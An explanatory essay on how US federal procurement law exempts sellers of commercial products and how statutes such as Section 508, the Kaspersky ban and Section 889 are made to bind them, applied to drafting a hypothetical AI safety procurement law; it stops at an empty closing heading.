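# How US procurement laws are made to bind sellers of commercial products, from Section 508 to Section 889, and how an AI safety law could do the same

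## Why a new procurement law may not reach commercial products

Federal procurement law is the set of US statutes and regulations on how government agencies buy goods and services. Congress often uses it to do more than get a good price. For example, it bars some suppliers and requires companies that want government business to give assurances about lobbying, labour conditions or the origin of their goods. But agencies also buy a lot of the same software and equipment as private customers. Since 1994, Congress has directed officials to exempt sellers of these commercial products from new procurement laws unless there is a good reason to include them.

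Some laws apply to ordinary commercial products anyway. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. A 2017 law bars the products of Kaspersky, a Russian cybersecurity company, and Section 889 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2019 bars certain telecommunications equipment from Huawei, ZTE and other Chinese companies. Anyone who wanted Congress to set safety conditions for the AI models that agencies buy would need to know how these laws reach commercial products, because buying a model that is also sold to the public would normally count as a commercial purchase.

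### From statute to contract clause

A procurement statute rarely binds a company directly. Congress usually addresses it to agencies, and a company becomes bound when it signs a contract with a clause that implements the statute. Those clauses come from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which the FAR Council describes as the primary set of rules for federal purchasing.

The Council's four members are the Office of Federal Procurement Policy (OFPP), the Defense Department, the General Services Administration and NASA (Federal Register notice, 2026). OFPP is part of the White House budget office, and its Administrator chairs the Council.

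After Congress passes a law, the Council drafts a clause and a "prescription", an instruction on when to use it. The Council publishes both, normally takes public comments, and issues a final rule. A contracting officer, who has authority to sign for the agency, then puts the clause into the invitation to bid and the contract. For example, 31 U.S.C. 1352 forbids companies to spend federal money on lobbying for federal contracts. The Council turned it into a certification, 52.203-11, that bidders make when they submit an offer. In the version of FAR Part 12 that agencies now use for commercial purchases, which the government publishes as *FAR Overhaul*, a table of required provisions lists this certification with the word "Statute" beside it.

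Part 12 is being rewritten. Agencies began using new text in 2025 through deviations, which are authorised departures from the published regulation. The Defense Department's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12* moved the department's contracting officers to the new version on February 1, 2026. OMB (2026), the White House budget office, has since announced a formal rulemaking to make the changes permanent. The FAR Council proposed the permanent Part 12 on September 18, 2026, with comments due by October 19. The proposal gives no date for a final rule, as the law firm Wiley notes in *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026).

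The older FAR put most duties on commercial sellers in one clause, 52.212-5. The proposal would drop that clause and have each remaining clause's prescription state whether it applies to commercial purchases, according to the National Law Review's *RFO Round Two* (2026). An agency would generally need a deviation to add any other clause. Wiley's lawyers expect that contractors would therefore also have to check the prescription and any deviation. If the Council wrote a new law's clause without expressly prescribing it for commercial purchases, the law would have trouble reaching commercial sellers, even if nobody had exempted those purchases from it.

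### Commercial products, commercial services and COTS items

The exemptions depend on three definitions. In 2018 Congress split the older term "commercial item" into "commercial product" and "commercial service". A rule in the Federal Register (2021) made the same split in the FAR without changing what agencies could buy under the commercial procedures.

In the basic case, a **commercial product** is one "of a type customarily used by the general public", or by private organisations for non-governmental purposes, that someone has sold, leased or licensed to the public or offered on those terms. The definition also covers a product that evolved from a commercial one and is not yet on the market, if it will be there in time for delivery to the government. It allows modifications that are customary in the trade, and minor ones made for federal needs, so a vendor that adjusts its software slightly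 for an agency is still selling a commercial product.

A **commercial service** can be support for a commercial product, such as installation, repair or training, from a source that offers similar services to the public on similar terms. It can also be a service that vendors sell competitively and in substantial quantities, at catalogue or market prices, for specific tasks or outcomes and under standard commercial terms.

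A **COTS item** (commercially available off-the-shelf item) is narrower. It is a commercial product in the core sense, sold in substantial quantities in the commercial marketplace and offered to the government without modification. It must also be an item "of supply", meaning goods, including construction material. When officials were writing this definition into the FAR, several companies and other commenters asked them to add services. Officials replied in the Federal Register (2009) that the statute defines a COTS item by reference only to the goods paragraph of the commercial-item definition, so services are "necessarily excluded". Two commenters asked again in the 2021 rulemaking, one of them requesting at least a clarification that commercial wireless service counts as a product. Officials refused again because Congress had not changed the COTS definition.

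This matters for AI because agencies can buy a model in more than one way. With a hosted model, the agency receives no copy of anything. The model runs on computers that the vendor controls, staff send it requests over a network, and the vendor charges by usage or by the number of users. This arrangement looks much like the second form of commercial service, at least where the vendor has a public price list and standard terms. It does not fit well as an item of supply. Similarly, ExecutiveGov's *FAR Council Seeks Comments on FAR Parts 16, 17, 35 Overhaul* (2026) reports that the Council's September 2026 proposals would treat cloud computing as an example of a metered, usage-based service.

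A vendor that licensed a model for an agency to run on the agency's own machines could reasonably claim to be selling a commercial product. The FAR's definition of commercial computer software covers software that is either a commercial product or a commercial service, and its definition of a commercial product includes things that a company licenses to the public. If the model was unmodified and widely sold, the vendor could also claim that it was a COTS item. None of these rules mentions AI models, so the classification of any particular sale is open to dispute, and a drafter would be unwise to let a law's reach depend on it.

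### Why Congress created the exemptions

The Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994 produced what are now sections 1905 and 1906 of title 41 of the U.S. Code, which deal with small purchases and with commercial products and services. The Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996 added what is now section 1907, for COTS items. The older wording of Part 12 states the general aim as acquisition policies "more closely resembling those of the commercial marketplace". That wording is reproduced in *far part 12 crosswalk*, a comparison of the old and new texts by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The *FAR Overhaul* text has the same aim. Agencies must buy commercial products or services when these meet their needs, and they should rely on the seller's own quality checks for products as far as practicable.

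The 2009 Federal Register notice, which answered comments from more than 50 respondents, gives the clearest view of the case for exempting sellers. Much of the argument concerned the Buy American Act, especially its test of where a product's components come from. Commenters said that government sales were typically a very small part of a COTS manufacturer's revenue, so manufacturers did not organise their supply chains around the government's rules. They said that tracking every component's origin took costly systems that no private customer asked for, and that a mistaken certification could expose a company to a civil false-claims case even if it had tried hard to comply. They argued that some firms stayed out of the federal market as a result, and that agencies lost access to good technology.

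Officials compromised on the Buy American Act. They waived its component test for commercially available off-the-shelf (COTS) goods but kept the requirement that the finished product be made in the United States. Two commenters had objected that the United States needed the Act as leverage to win access to foreign markets. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy considered each of the other candidate laws separately. It waived a requirement for sellers to certify and estimate recycled content, which environmental officials themselves regarded as a paperwork exercise for COTS goods. It declined to waive ten others, including the Trade Agreements Act and the Comptroller General's right to examine contractors' records.

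That record suggests that officials are likely to exempt sellers of commercial products from a duty to trace or certify something they do not otherwise track. OFPP was more willing to keep laws that serve a wider government interest, even when they inconvenienced sellers.

### The three exemption provisions

Sections 1905, 1906 and 1907 each require the FAR to contain a list of laws that do not apply to a class of purchase. The laws each section covers are listed by default. The table shows how the sections differ. Section 1906 has two rows because it has a separate provision for subcontracts.

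| Provision | Class of purchase | Who decides | What keeps a law off the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 U.S.C. 1905 | Contracts and subcontracts at or below the simplified acquisition threshold | FAR Council | Criminal or civil penalties; an express override naming section 1905; a best-interest determination |
| 41 U.S.C. 1906(b) | Contracts for commercial products and commercial services | FAR Council | Criminal or civil penalties; an express override naming section 1906; a best-interest determination |
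| 41 U.S.C. 1906(c) | Subcontracts under a contract for commercial products or commercial services | FAR Council | The same as for section 1906(b), with a separate determination for subcontracts |
| 41 U.S.C. 1907 | Contracts for COTS items | OFPP Administrator | Criminal or civil penalties; an express override naming section 1907; a best-interest determination |

The simplified acquisition threshold in the first row is the contract value up to which agencies may use lighter purchasing procedures. The new Part 12 sets a separate, higher ceiling of $9 million on simplified procedures for commercial purchases.

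Section 1906 matters most for commercial technology, and its scope depends on how subsection (d) defines a covered law. The U.S. Code's *List of laws inapplicable to procurements of commercial products and commercial services* defines it as a law that the Council determines "sets forth policies, procedures, requirements, or restrictions for the procurement of property or services" by the federal government. The definition excludes any law that "provides for criminal or civil penalties". It also excludes any law that mentions section 1906 specifically and declares that it applies to commercial purchases despite that section.

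The second exception, the express override, is easy to miss. It lets Congress exclude a law from section 1906 by saying so in that law, without any official's agreement. When officials added the Kaspersky ban to the FAR in 2018, their notice summarised section 1906 but left out this exception. A reader who relied on that summary would think a law could escape section 1906 only if it carried penalties or received a determination from the Council.

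The opening words of the definition limit it to laws about what the government buys, and they leave it to the Council to determine which laws those are. A statute that imposed the same safety rule on every seller of a product, whoever the customer, would probably fall outside the definition, so no one could list it as inapplicable. Section 1907, the U.S. Code's *List of laws inapplicable to procurements of commercially available off-the-shelf items*, draws this line more explicitly, covering only laws that the OFPP Administrator determines impose "Federal Government-unique" requirements on companies with COTS contracts. It also excludes one section of the Small Business Act and the procedures for protesting contract awards.

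The penalties exception applies to "a provision of law" that provides for penalties. The 2009 notice seems to offer an example, since it put the lobbying statute, which carries civil penalties, in a separate category as a law not subject to waiver. But the definition does not make clear whether a penalty elsewhere in the same act is enough, so a drafter who wanted to rely on the exception would be safer putting the penalty in the same section as the duty.

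The Defense Department has a parallel exemption of its own, at 10 U.S.C. 3452.

### Listing and petitions

The exemption takes effect only when officials put a covered law on the list. Under the U.S. Code, a law "properly included on the list" does not apply to the class of purchase in question, and each of the three sections specifies that it does not exempt those purchases from unlisted laws.

Officials can be slow to decide which laws don't apply to COTS products. Congress ordered a list of those laws in February 1996. Officials published a preliminary notice with candidate laws in January 2003 and a proposed rule a year later. The OFPP Administrator made the determination in February 2008, and the final rule took effect in February 2009. For thirteen years, there was no COTS list to exempt these products from any law.

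The current lists are on a government web page, *Inapplicable Laws*. The lists for commercial contracts and commercial subcontracts both include the Drug-Free Workplace Act, which requires contractors to maintain an anti-drug policy for their staff. So a software company can sell its ordinary product to an agency without having to maintain such a policy. One of the Act's provisions is also on the list for small purchases, except where the contractor is an individual.

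Other entries exempt sellers from only part of a law. The COTS list exempts them from the compliance plan and certification required by a 2013 statute on human trafficking, but not from the rest of that statute. The kickbacks entry in the commercial contract list likewise covers only the requirement for a contract clause and "certain other requirements". Officials can thus keep a prohibition in force for commercial sellers while exempting them from the related paperwork. A drafter who wants that paperwork as proof of compliance may not get it.

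The statutes require the FAR to include the lists, but the new Part 12 only gives the address of the page where they appear. If the Council makes that arrangement permanent, a party that wanted to enforce a listed law could argue that the law was not "properly included" on a list, because the list is outside the regulation. It is hard to say whether a court would accept that argument.

Under sections 1905 and 1906, a person may petition the OFPP Administrator about a covered law that is missing from a list and for which the Council has made no written determination. Unless the Council makes a best-interest determination within 60 days of the petition, the Administrator must add the law to the list.

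The procedure only covers adding a law to a list, and neither section lets anyone petition to remove one. Section 1907 has no petition clause, so a COTS seller with a complaint specific to its list has to raise it another way.

### An invented law, from enactment to outcome

Suppose Congress passes a Translation Software Testing Act. Its one operative sentence lets an agency buy machine-translation software only if the seller supplies the results of an accuracy test. The act contains no penalties and does not mention commercial products or sections 1905 to 1907.

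This is a covered law because it sets a requirement for government purchases and fits neither exception, so by default the Council lists it as inapplicable to commercial products. The OFPP Administrator starts from the same default under section 1907, because only companies that sell to the government have to supply the results.

The Council might decide to keep commercial sellers under the act, reasoning that nearly all translation software is commercial and that an exemption would leave the act with almost nothing to govern. It would then make a written determination that exempting commercial contracts would not be in the government's best interest, and publish a clause with a prescription that covers commercial purchases. Officials did this for the Kaspersky ban and for the first part of Section 889. The Council would also have to make the same finding for subcontracts and for purchases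 below the threshold, and the Administrator would have to make one for COTS items. A small order for an unmodified, widely sold translation package belongs to all of these classes, and a listing under any one of the three sections would exempt the seller from the act. An express override would likewise have to name all three sections, because each requires the new law to refer to it by name.

The Council might instead find the test too burdensome and list the act. Agencies could then buy ordinary translation software without any test results, and the act would apply only to software that a contractor wrote specially for an agency. Another rule might keep a contracting officer from requiring the results anyway. Under the new Part 12, agencies should generally not require sellers of commercial software to hand over technical information that the sellers do not customarily give to the public.

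Or the Council might do nothing, perhaps because it has a backlog. The act would then be unlisted and would still apply to commercial purchases, but contracting officers would have no clause to put in their contracts. Suppose a translation company petitions the Administrator, who receives the petition on March 1. If the Council has made no determination by April 30, the Administrator must list the act, which exempts commercial purchases from it. Those who want the law to bind commercial sellers therefore have to persuade the Council to make a determination in time.

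The Council might also apply the act to companies that contract directly with an agency but exempt their subcontractors. If a company then sold an agency a document-management system containing another firm's translation engine, the act could bind the seller but not the engine's maker. However, section 1906's subcontract provisions do not authorise any waiver where the main contractor resells another firm's commercial product or service without adding value, so a software maker cannot escape a law just by selling to the agency through a reseller.

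## Writing a law that overrides the exemption

The invented translation act did not mention commercial products, so officials could decide whether ordinary software companies had to comply. Congress can make that decision itself by writing a law that names the exemption provisions and overrides them, or one that carries a penalty. It can also stay silent and rely on officials to make a best-interest determination, as it did with the Kaspersky ban and Section 889. Or it can place the duty on the agency instead of the seller, as it did with Section 508. Nearly all of the laws discussed here combine two of these methods.

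### Relying on officials to make a determination

Congress enacted the Kaspersky ban in December 2017, as section 1634 of the annual defence authorization act. It forbids agencies to use the company's hardware, software or services from October 1, 2018. Officials published the contract rules in the Federal Register in June 2018, as *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Use of Products and Services of Kaspersky Lab* (2018). They wrote that the law "does not specifically address" purchases of commercial items, but that buying from Kaspersky carried an unacceptable level of risk for the government. That risk, they wrote, was "not alleviated by the fact" that the seller also offered the product to the public, or by the small size of a purchase. The FAR Council therefore applied the rules to commercial items and small purchases, and the OFPP Administrator applied them to COTS items.

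Officials also wrote that if the rules left these purchases out, agencies might face "increased exposure for violating the law" by unknowingly buying a banned product. Agencies would still have been banned from using Kaspersky products, but no contract term would have required commercial sellers to keep those products out of what they delivered.

In August 2019 officials reused both arguments almost word for word for Part A of Section 889, which limits what agencies buy. The Federal Register's *Prohibition on Contracting for Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Services or Equipment* (2019) repeats the admission that the law does not specifically address commercial items and the finding that public sale does not reduce the risk, changing only the description of the banned goods.

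Part B bars contracts with companies that use the banned equipment, even if they use it only in work unrelated to the government. The Federal Register's *Prohibition on Contracting With Entities Using Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Services* (2020) repeats most of the earlier reasoning, but it places the risk "in contracting with entities that use" the equipment and omits the sentence about agencies unknowingly acquiring banned goods.

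The reasoning fits Part B less well, because the Part B risk lies in the seller's own network, and we learn little about that network from whether the public can buy the product. Officials gave a better reason elsewhere in the notice, where they said that foreign spies could take sensitive data from contractors' systems and that a disruption at a contractor could spread to the agencies that depend on it. One could object that a company selling off-the-shelf office chairs holds few government secrets, yet the determination does not distinguish it from a company that runs an agency's payroll.

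Officials also did not weigh the costs in the determination. In the same notice, they estimated that Part B would cost the public at least $12 billion in its first year, and they expected some commercial firms to leave the federal market. They described the effect on makers of COTS items and other industries as "not well understood". In the 2008 COTS review, by contrast, OFPP had exempted sellers from even a recycled-content certification. Officials seem willing to accept very large costs for a ban on suppliers that they regard as a foreign intelligence threat. That is weak evidence of how they would treat a law on testing or product quality, where commercial sellers could make their usual complaints about burden.

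A determination is not automatic. The government's *Inapplicable Laws* page, which lists laws that do not apply to commercial purchases, includes 10 U.S.C. 983. That law denies contracts to universities that keep military recruiters or officer-training programmes off campus. Congress presumably cared about it too, but officials have left commercial purchases exempt.

Congress probably helped the two supplier bans by fixing the date on which each took effect. Officials wrote the rules to meet those dates, and published the Part A rule on the day Part A took effect. They issued all three rules without the usual prior public comment, citing urgency or the deadline. A sponsor who plans to rely on a determination should therefore set a date on which the law takes effect whether or not officials are ready.

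The three notices also leave a small legal gap, because their findings refer only to contracts and section 1906 requires a separate determination for subcontracts. The clauses for the Kaspersky ban and Part A still require contractors to pass duties down to their subcontractors, so a subcontractor could argue that the Council never made the necessary finding. Officials would have a good answer, since section 1906 exempts subcontracts only from laws on the list.

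### Naming the exemption in the statute

Congress has written some of its clearest overrides to protect American textile makers. The Kissell Amendment, part of the 2009 economic stimulus act, requires the Department of Homeland Security to buy American-made clothing, tents and similar goods when they relate directly to national security. According to the U.S. Code's *Requirement to Buy Certain Items Related to National Security Interests*, it is "applicable to contracts and subcontracts for the procurement of commercial products notwithstanding section 1906". The same sentence excludes commercial fibres and fabrics, and commercial individual equipment made from them, from the override.

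The Berry Amendment is an older law that makes the Defense Department buy American food, clothing and textiles. Its override, in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, uses the same words as Kissell's without the carve-outs. Neither law overrides section 1905 in general terms, and there was little need to, because both exempt most small purchases. Kissell's limit is the simplified acquisition threshold, and Berry's is $150,000, with a lower limit for American flags.

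The history of Kissell shows why a sponsor might insist on an override. Textile World's *Textile Makers Seek Government Help* recounts that textile manufacturers had tried for several years to extend the Berry rules to other agencies. They saw an opening when Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, but Congress balked because agencies opposed the restrictions. The manufacturers won in 2009 with a law that included an override. Without it, the law would have needed a favourable determination from senior procurement officials, some of them from the kind of agency that had resisted the idea.

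But a drafter who copied the override in Kissell or Berry today could leave out commercial services. Both laws once applied to "commercial items", a term that covered services as well as goods. When Congress split that term in 2018, it changed both overrides to "commercial products" (the U.S. Code's amendment notes show the change for Kissell). The change makes little difference for tents, but it could matter a great deal for hosted software, which an agency would probably buy as a commercial service. Arguably the override still works for services, because section 1906 lets a law override the exemption by declaring that it applies to commercial products "or" commercial services, but it would be safer to name both.

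Unlike Kissell and Berry, a neighbouring law on specialty metals, such as titanium and certain steels, explicitly mentions section 1907, the exemption for COTS items. It bars the Defense Department from acquiring aircraft, ships and other military goods that contain foreign specialty metals, and the U.S. Code applies it to commercial products "notwithstanding sections 1906 and 1907". Congress then wrote an exemption for most COTS items into the law, but kept some covered, including unprocessed metal and some magnets and fasteners. This let Congress choose the exceptions product by product, whereas a listing under section 1907 would have let officials exempt all COTS purchases together.

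An override that cites the exemption by section number must also be updated when that number changes. Congress renumbered its procurement statutes in 2011, and the provision that Berry had cited as section 34 of an older act became section 1906. Congress corrected Berry at once. Its correction to the specialty metals law failed because it called for replacing the words "section 34", but the law read "sections 34 and 35". Congress fixed that in 2014 and updated Kissell only in 2018. There is no sign that either override lapsed in the meantime. Still, a drafter could guard against the problem by describing the purchases that the law covers as well as citing the exemption by number.

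The IoT Cybersecurity Improvement Act of 2020 is a partial override. It covers Internet of Things devices, which are ordinary devices such as cameras and sensors that connect to a network. Under Title 15 of the U.S. Code, an agency head may not buy or use such a device if the agency's chief information officer finds, while reviewing the contract, that using it would prevent compliance with federal security standards. The ban applies to small purchases "notwithstanding section 1905", but it does not override section 1906 or 1907.

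This is an odd choice, because many connected devices are commercial products. Congress kept the ban in force for a small order of off-the-shelf cameras, but the Council could still exempt the same order as a commercial purchase. A seller could argue that because Congress named only one exemption to override, it meant the others to apply as usual.

The act relies on officials in other ways too. The ban applies to a particular device only if the chief information officer makes an adverse finding, and the same officer can enable a waiver on grounds of national security, research or alternative protection. The procurement ban also came with no explicit instruction to write a contract clause. Congress put its order to revise the FAR in the neighbouring section on reporting security flaws, and that order covers only "the provisions under this section", and only "as necessary".

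### Attaching a penalty

A penalty takes a law outside all three sections and the Defense Department's parallel exemption, so a single penalty can replace several overrides. It works whether officials classify a purchase as a product, a service or a COTS item. The U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts* sets no minimum amount for the penalty, so a modest fine would seem to be enough.

For both the Kaspersky ban and Section 889, officials relied on a determination instead of this exception. One difficulty with using the exception is that someone has to be liable for the penalty. Most of the laws in this section tell agencies what they may buy, and it would be strange to fine an agency for a bad purchase. A penalty fits better where the law also requires something of the seller. In the translation act, for example, Congress could fine a company that knowingly submitted false test results.

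Such a fine might not protect the rest of the act from the exemption, even if Congress put the fine in the same section as the duty to test. A seller might argue that the exemption still covers everything but the fine. The seller could also point out that a company can already face a civil false-claims case over a false statement in a contract, and that nobody concludes from this that every procurement law carries penalties.

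Unlike an override, a penalty would also give commercial sellers, who already complain about the risk of false-claims cases, another reason to stay out of the federal market. An express override seems the better tool for most laws, and a penalty is worth adding only if Congress wants to punish the conduct anyway.

### Placing the duty on the agency

A drafter might avoid the exemptions by regulating agencies instead of sellers. Section 1907 gives this approach some support because, as written in the U.S. Code, it covers only laws that impose requirements "on persons whom the Federal Government has awarded contracts" for COTS items. A ban on agencies buying or using a product doesn't directly require anything of those persons, so it arguably could never belong on the COTS list.

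Section 1906 has no such limit. It covers laws that set restrictions on procurement "by the Federal Government", and a ban on what agencies may buy is plainly such a restriction. Since every COTS item is also a commercial product, a listing under section 1906 would exempt COTS purchases too. Officials have listed laws of this type, including the campus-recruiting law, which works by denying contracts. The *Inapplicable Laws* page also exempts small purchases from a statute that bars agencies from spending appropriated funds on contracts with companies that fail to report on their employment of veterans.

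Congress also seems not to trust the idea that a law escapes section 1906 if it places the duty on the agency. The Berry and Kissell amendments restrict how departments spend their money, and the specialty metals law restricts what the Defense Department acquires. None of them would have needed an override if that idea were right. The OFPP Administrator likewise made COTS determinations for the Kaspersky ban and both parts of Section 889, although these are also addressed to agencies. The Administrator may only have been cautious, or may have thought that the new contract clauses brought the laws within section 1907 by binding sellers. Either way, a drafter should not count on avoiding the exemption by placing the duty on the agency.

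Forbidding agencies to *use* a product, as well as to buy it, would help. A listing under section 1906 means that a law "does not apply to purchases" of commercial products, but it does not obviously lift a ban on using them. The Kaspersky law forbids use, so even if the Council had listed that law, an agency that bought the company's antivirus software probably could not have run it. Part A of Section 889 forbids agencies to procure or obtain equipment and to extend or renew contracts for it, so a listing could have freed commercial purchases from that ban altogether.

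This makes the second argument in the 2019 determination rather puzzling. Officials warned that agencies might violate Part A if the rule left out commercial purchases, but if Part A did not apply to those purchases, making them could not violate it. The officials may have assumed that the statute would still bind agencies even where commercial sellers were exempt from the clause. If so, they leaned toward the view that a duty on the agency survives the exemption, though they didn't state it as a legal position.

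Suppose the duty does survive. The agency still has to find out what it is buying, and without a clause it gets little help from the seller. The Section 889 rules show what a clause and the accompanying representation provide:

- The seller must state in its offer whether the product contains banned equipment and, if it does, give details.
- The seller promises not to supply banned equipment, and must report any that it discovers during the contract within one business day.
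- Subcontractors take on the reporting duty too.
- If the seller's statement is inaccurate, the agency can treat it as a breach of contract, which "can lead to cancellation, termination, and financial consequences", as officials noted in the 2020 Federal Register notice.

Without these terms, an agency might discover a problem only after installing the product and then have to pay for the replacement itself. In the 2018 Federal Register notice for the Kaspersky rule, officials gave the expense of replacing banned products as a reason for issuing the rule quickly.

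Section 508 avoids part of this problem. The FAR tells agencies to write the accessibility standards into the documents that describe what they need, so a seller that accepts a contract on those terms has agreed to meet the standards, even though no special clause exists. *Section 508-Based Standards in Information and Communication Technology* (2021), the Federal Register notice that updated the rules, states that determinations under sections 1905 to 1907 "are not required". It adds that the update created no new clause and that the standards already applied to all purchases of information and communication technology.

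That statement supports only the conclusion that once a law applies to commercial purchases through agencies' own specifications, officials can update its standards without a new determination. The officials were amending rules that had covered commercial purchases for years, and they did not explain how the standards came to apply to those purchases when the FAR first adopted them in 2001. They also did not claim that the exemptions never apply to a duty placed on agencies. Still, being able to update standards this way is useful for a law whose technical requirements will need frequent revision.

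Section 508 also depends less on willing officials because people with disabilities can sue to enforce it. Officials acknowledged in the 2021 notice that this left them "little flexibility" to adopt alternatives to the standards. A duty on agencies is much weaker if nobody outside the government can enforce it.

### What an unwilling administration could do

None of these methods removes officials from the process, but they differ a lot in how much officials can undo.

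| Method | What officials must still do | How a later administration could weaken the law |
|---|---|---|
| Best-interest determination | Make the written findings and issue a clause | Withdraw the findings and list the law as inapplicable |
| Express override | Issue a clause | Delay or narrow the clause; only Congress can remove the override |
| Penalty | Issue a clause and bring cases | Stop bringing cases; only Congress can remove the penalty |
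| Duty on the agency | Write the requirement into each purchase | Use exceptions freely, or list the law under section 1905 or 1906 |

A determination is the least secure way to override the exemption. Sections 1905 to 1907 do not forbid officials to withdraw one, and they set no procedure for doing so. If the Council changed its mind, the default rule would presumably apply again and the law would go on the list. The statute depends only on whether the Council "makes" a determination, so a challenger might argue that a single one keeps a law off the list permanently, but the text does not settle this. A new administration might hesitate to exempt Chinese telecommunications equipment from a security ban, but it would face less criticism for exempting sellers from a testing rule that few voters have heard of.

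A law with an express override or a penalty is harder to escape, because officials cannot properly list it as inapplicable to commercial products and companies cannot force them to by petition. But officials can still delay the clause that would bind sellers.

Agencies can also reduce the paperwork while the prohibition remains in force. After the Part A rule took effect, the General Services Administration issued a deviation that dropped the required representations for low-risk and medium-risk orders under its own standing contracts. The ban still applied to those orders, but the agency no longer collected a statement from the seller for each one. The agency may have had good reasons, since many of those orders probably posed little danger. But the deviation shows that an agency can give up much of its evidence of compliance without any change in the statute. If Congress considers a seller's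 statement essential, it should require that statement in the law.

The sponsors of the translation act could apply these lessons in a fairly short section. It would forbid agencies to buy or use untested translation software, and require each seller to state in its offer that the test results are genuine. It would state that it applies, notwithstanding sections 1905, 1906 and 1907 of title 41, to contracts and subcontracts of any value for commercial products, commercial services and COTS items. It would also order the FAR Council to issue a clause for commercial purchases by a set date, and the ban on agencies would begin on that date even if the clause is late.

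An override that cites only title 41 would still leave a gap at the Defense Department, which has its own exemption at 10 U.S.C. 3452. That exemption expressly leaves the Berry Amendment and the specialty metals law in force, but any other law without a penalty must refer to the exemption specifically to apply to the department's purchases of commercial products.

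## Getting a requirement into Defense Department commercial contracts

The Defense Department follows the FAR, but its own supplement, the DFARS, adds clauses that other agencies do not use. The department's separate exemption for commercial sellers, 10 U.S.C. 3452, mostly concerns those added clauses. Congress rewrote most of that exemption on December 18, 2025, in section 1821 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026. A law can still bind commercial sellers despite the exemption by referring to it by number, but including a penalty no longer has that effect. If officials ignore a new defense-only law, commercial sellers will now probably be exempt from it.

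### The old lists

Before the rewrite, section 3452 worked much like section 1906. It required the DFARS to list the "defense-unique" laws that did not apply to commercial purchases, with separate lists for subcontracts and COTS items. The lists also included clauses based only on a regulation, policy or executive order. The Under Secretary responsible for acquisition made the best-interest determinations. Section 3452 had the same exceptions for penalties and express overrides, and added others for the Berry Amendment and the specialty metals law.

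These lists took years to produce and exempted commercial sellers from very little. Congress ordered them in December 2016, and the Department of Defense issued its first final rule, *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2023), in November 2023. For commercial purchases in general, the rule's new list of clauses without a basis in statute had one entry, a provision on alternative line items in proposals. A second rule, *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2024), followed a review of requirements going back to 1994. By the department's account, it exempted commercial sellers from one more provision and one more clause.

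Sellers of COTS items got broader exemptions. The 2023 list of laws that did not apply to them included two on reporting cyber incidents. The 2024 rule also exempted them from six provisions and clauses, including those on safeguarding defence information and the department's cybersecurity certification scheme.

Companies complained about how officials made these choices. In the first rulemaking, one commenter said that none of the best-interest determinations took proper account of commercial practice, and asked the department to publish them. Officials replied that this was outside the scope of the rule. In the second rulemaking, a commenter asked for an explanation of each decision. Officials pointed to their earlier description of the analysis and said they had considered reasons such as national security, domestic preference, health and safety, and "protection of the Government". Those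 reasons are broad enough to justify keeping almost any clause.

### The case for fewer clauses

Congress had been pushing for fewer clauses since 2008, when it ordered the department to plan how to minimise "government-unique" clauses in commercial contracts. In 2016 it directed that, as far as practicable, the DFARS require a clause in those contracts only if a law or executive order called for it or if it was consistent with standard commercial practice. A year later Congress ordered a review of the clauses.

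The main argument against special requirements is that they keep good suppliers away. Wiley's *FY2026 NDAA Aims to Bolster Commercial Acquisition* explains the 2025 changes as a response to requirements that made government work less appealing to commercial providers. In GovCIO's *NDAA Ushers in Procurement Reforms to Break Pentagon Stovepipes*, a defence official says that small companies fail partly because they take too long to learn the procurement process. The problem could affect many firms. The Department of Defense estimated in 2023 that almost 14,000 small businesses a year won its commercial contracts above the smallest purchase size, and that perhaps twice as many small firms worked as subcontractors.

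Relief from one rule may achieve little while others remain. According to the National Law Review, even when the department waived the requirement for certified pricing data, contractors often still had to follow government-specific accounting rules or undergo audits of their business systems.

Congress and the administration both want the Defense Department to buy faster, with less regulation, and to buy more commercially. The law firm Haynes Boone (2025) notes that the act shares these themes, among others, with memoranda that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released in November 2025. Officials with those priorities are unlikely to add a new AI safety clause for commercial sellers on their own initiative.

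It is harder to tell how many companies the clauses have driven away. Cutting them also has a drawback, because once the department exempts COTS sellers from the clause on cyber incidents, it may not learn of a break-in at one of them through the seller's contract. A duty to report AI safety incidents would be just as "government-unique", so a seller could object to it on the same grounds.

### What section 1821 changed

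The old lists set out what did not apply to commercial purchases, while the new ones set out the clauses that may apply. The table compares the two versions, using the current text in the U.S. Code's *Relationship of Other Provisions of Law to Procurement of Commercial Products*.

| Subsection | Before December 2025 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Government-wide laws | Laws on the FAR's exemption lists do not apply to the department's commercial purchases | Unchanged |
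| (b) Prime contracts | A list of defence-only requirements that do not apply | A list of defence-only clauses that "may be applied" |
| (c) Subcontracts | A list of requirements that do not apply | A list of defence-only clauses that "may be applied" |
| (d) COTS items | A list of requirements that do not apply to contracts | A list of defence-only clauses that "are applicable" to contracts or subcontracts |
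| (e) Special treatment | Laws that officials could not put on any of the three exemption lists | Laws whose clauses must appear on the lists for prime contracts and subcontracts |

A prime contract is one that a company signs with the department itself. If an AI safety law covered all agencies, and the FAR Council wrote a FAR clause for it and kept the law off the FAR's exemption lists, subsection (a) would not keep the clause out of the department's prime contracts. The new lists matter mainly for a law that covers only the Defense Department, or for a clause that the department writes itself.

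If an official never acted on one of those laws, the old text left it in force for commercial purchases, but the new text leaves its clause off the list. Similarly, under the department's rewritten DFARS, a clause does not apply to commercial products and services if the instructions for using it do not mention them, according to Wiley's *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* (2026).

Congress also dropped the written best-interest determination. The Secretary of Defense must publish the lists, but section 3452 gives no test for choosing clauses beyond the guaranteed ones. A Secretary who dislikes a testing requirement could leave it out without explaining why. Companies also have less protection, because the department can list a burdensome clause without first finding that commercial sellers should bear it.

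Subsection (b) lists clauses that "may be applied" to the department's prime contracts but does not say that *only* those clauses may be used, so a contracting officer might argue that an unlisted clause is still allowed. That argument seems weak, because the list would have little purpose if other clauses could be applied as well. It has some support, though, because Congress wrote an outright prohibition for subcontracts but not for prime contracts.

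The new lists contain clauses, whereas the old ones could exempt purchases from a law itself. If Congress forbade the department to buy untested AI models and the Secretary left the matching clause off the list, the department would still have to obey the ban, but it would have no promise from the seller to rely on.

### Laws with a guaranteed place

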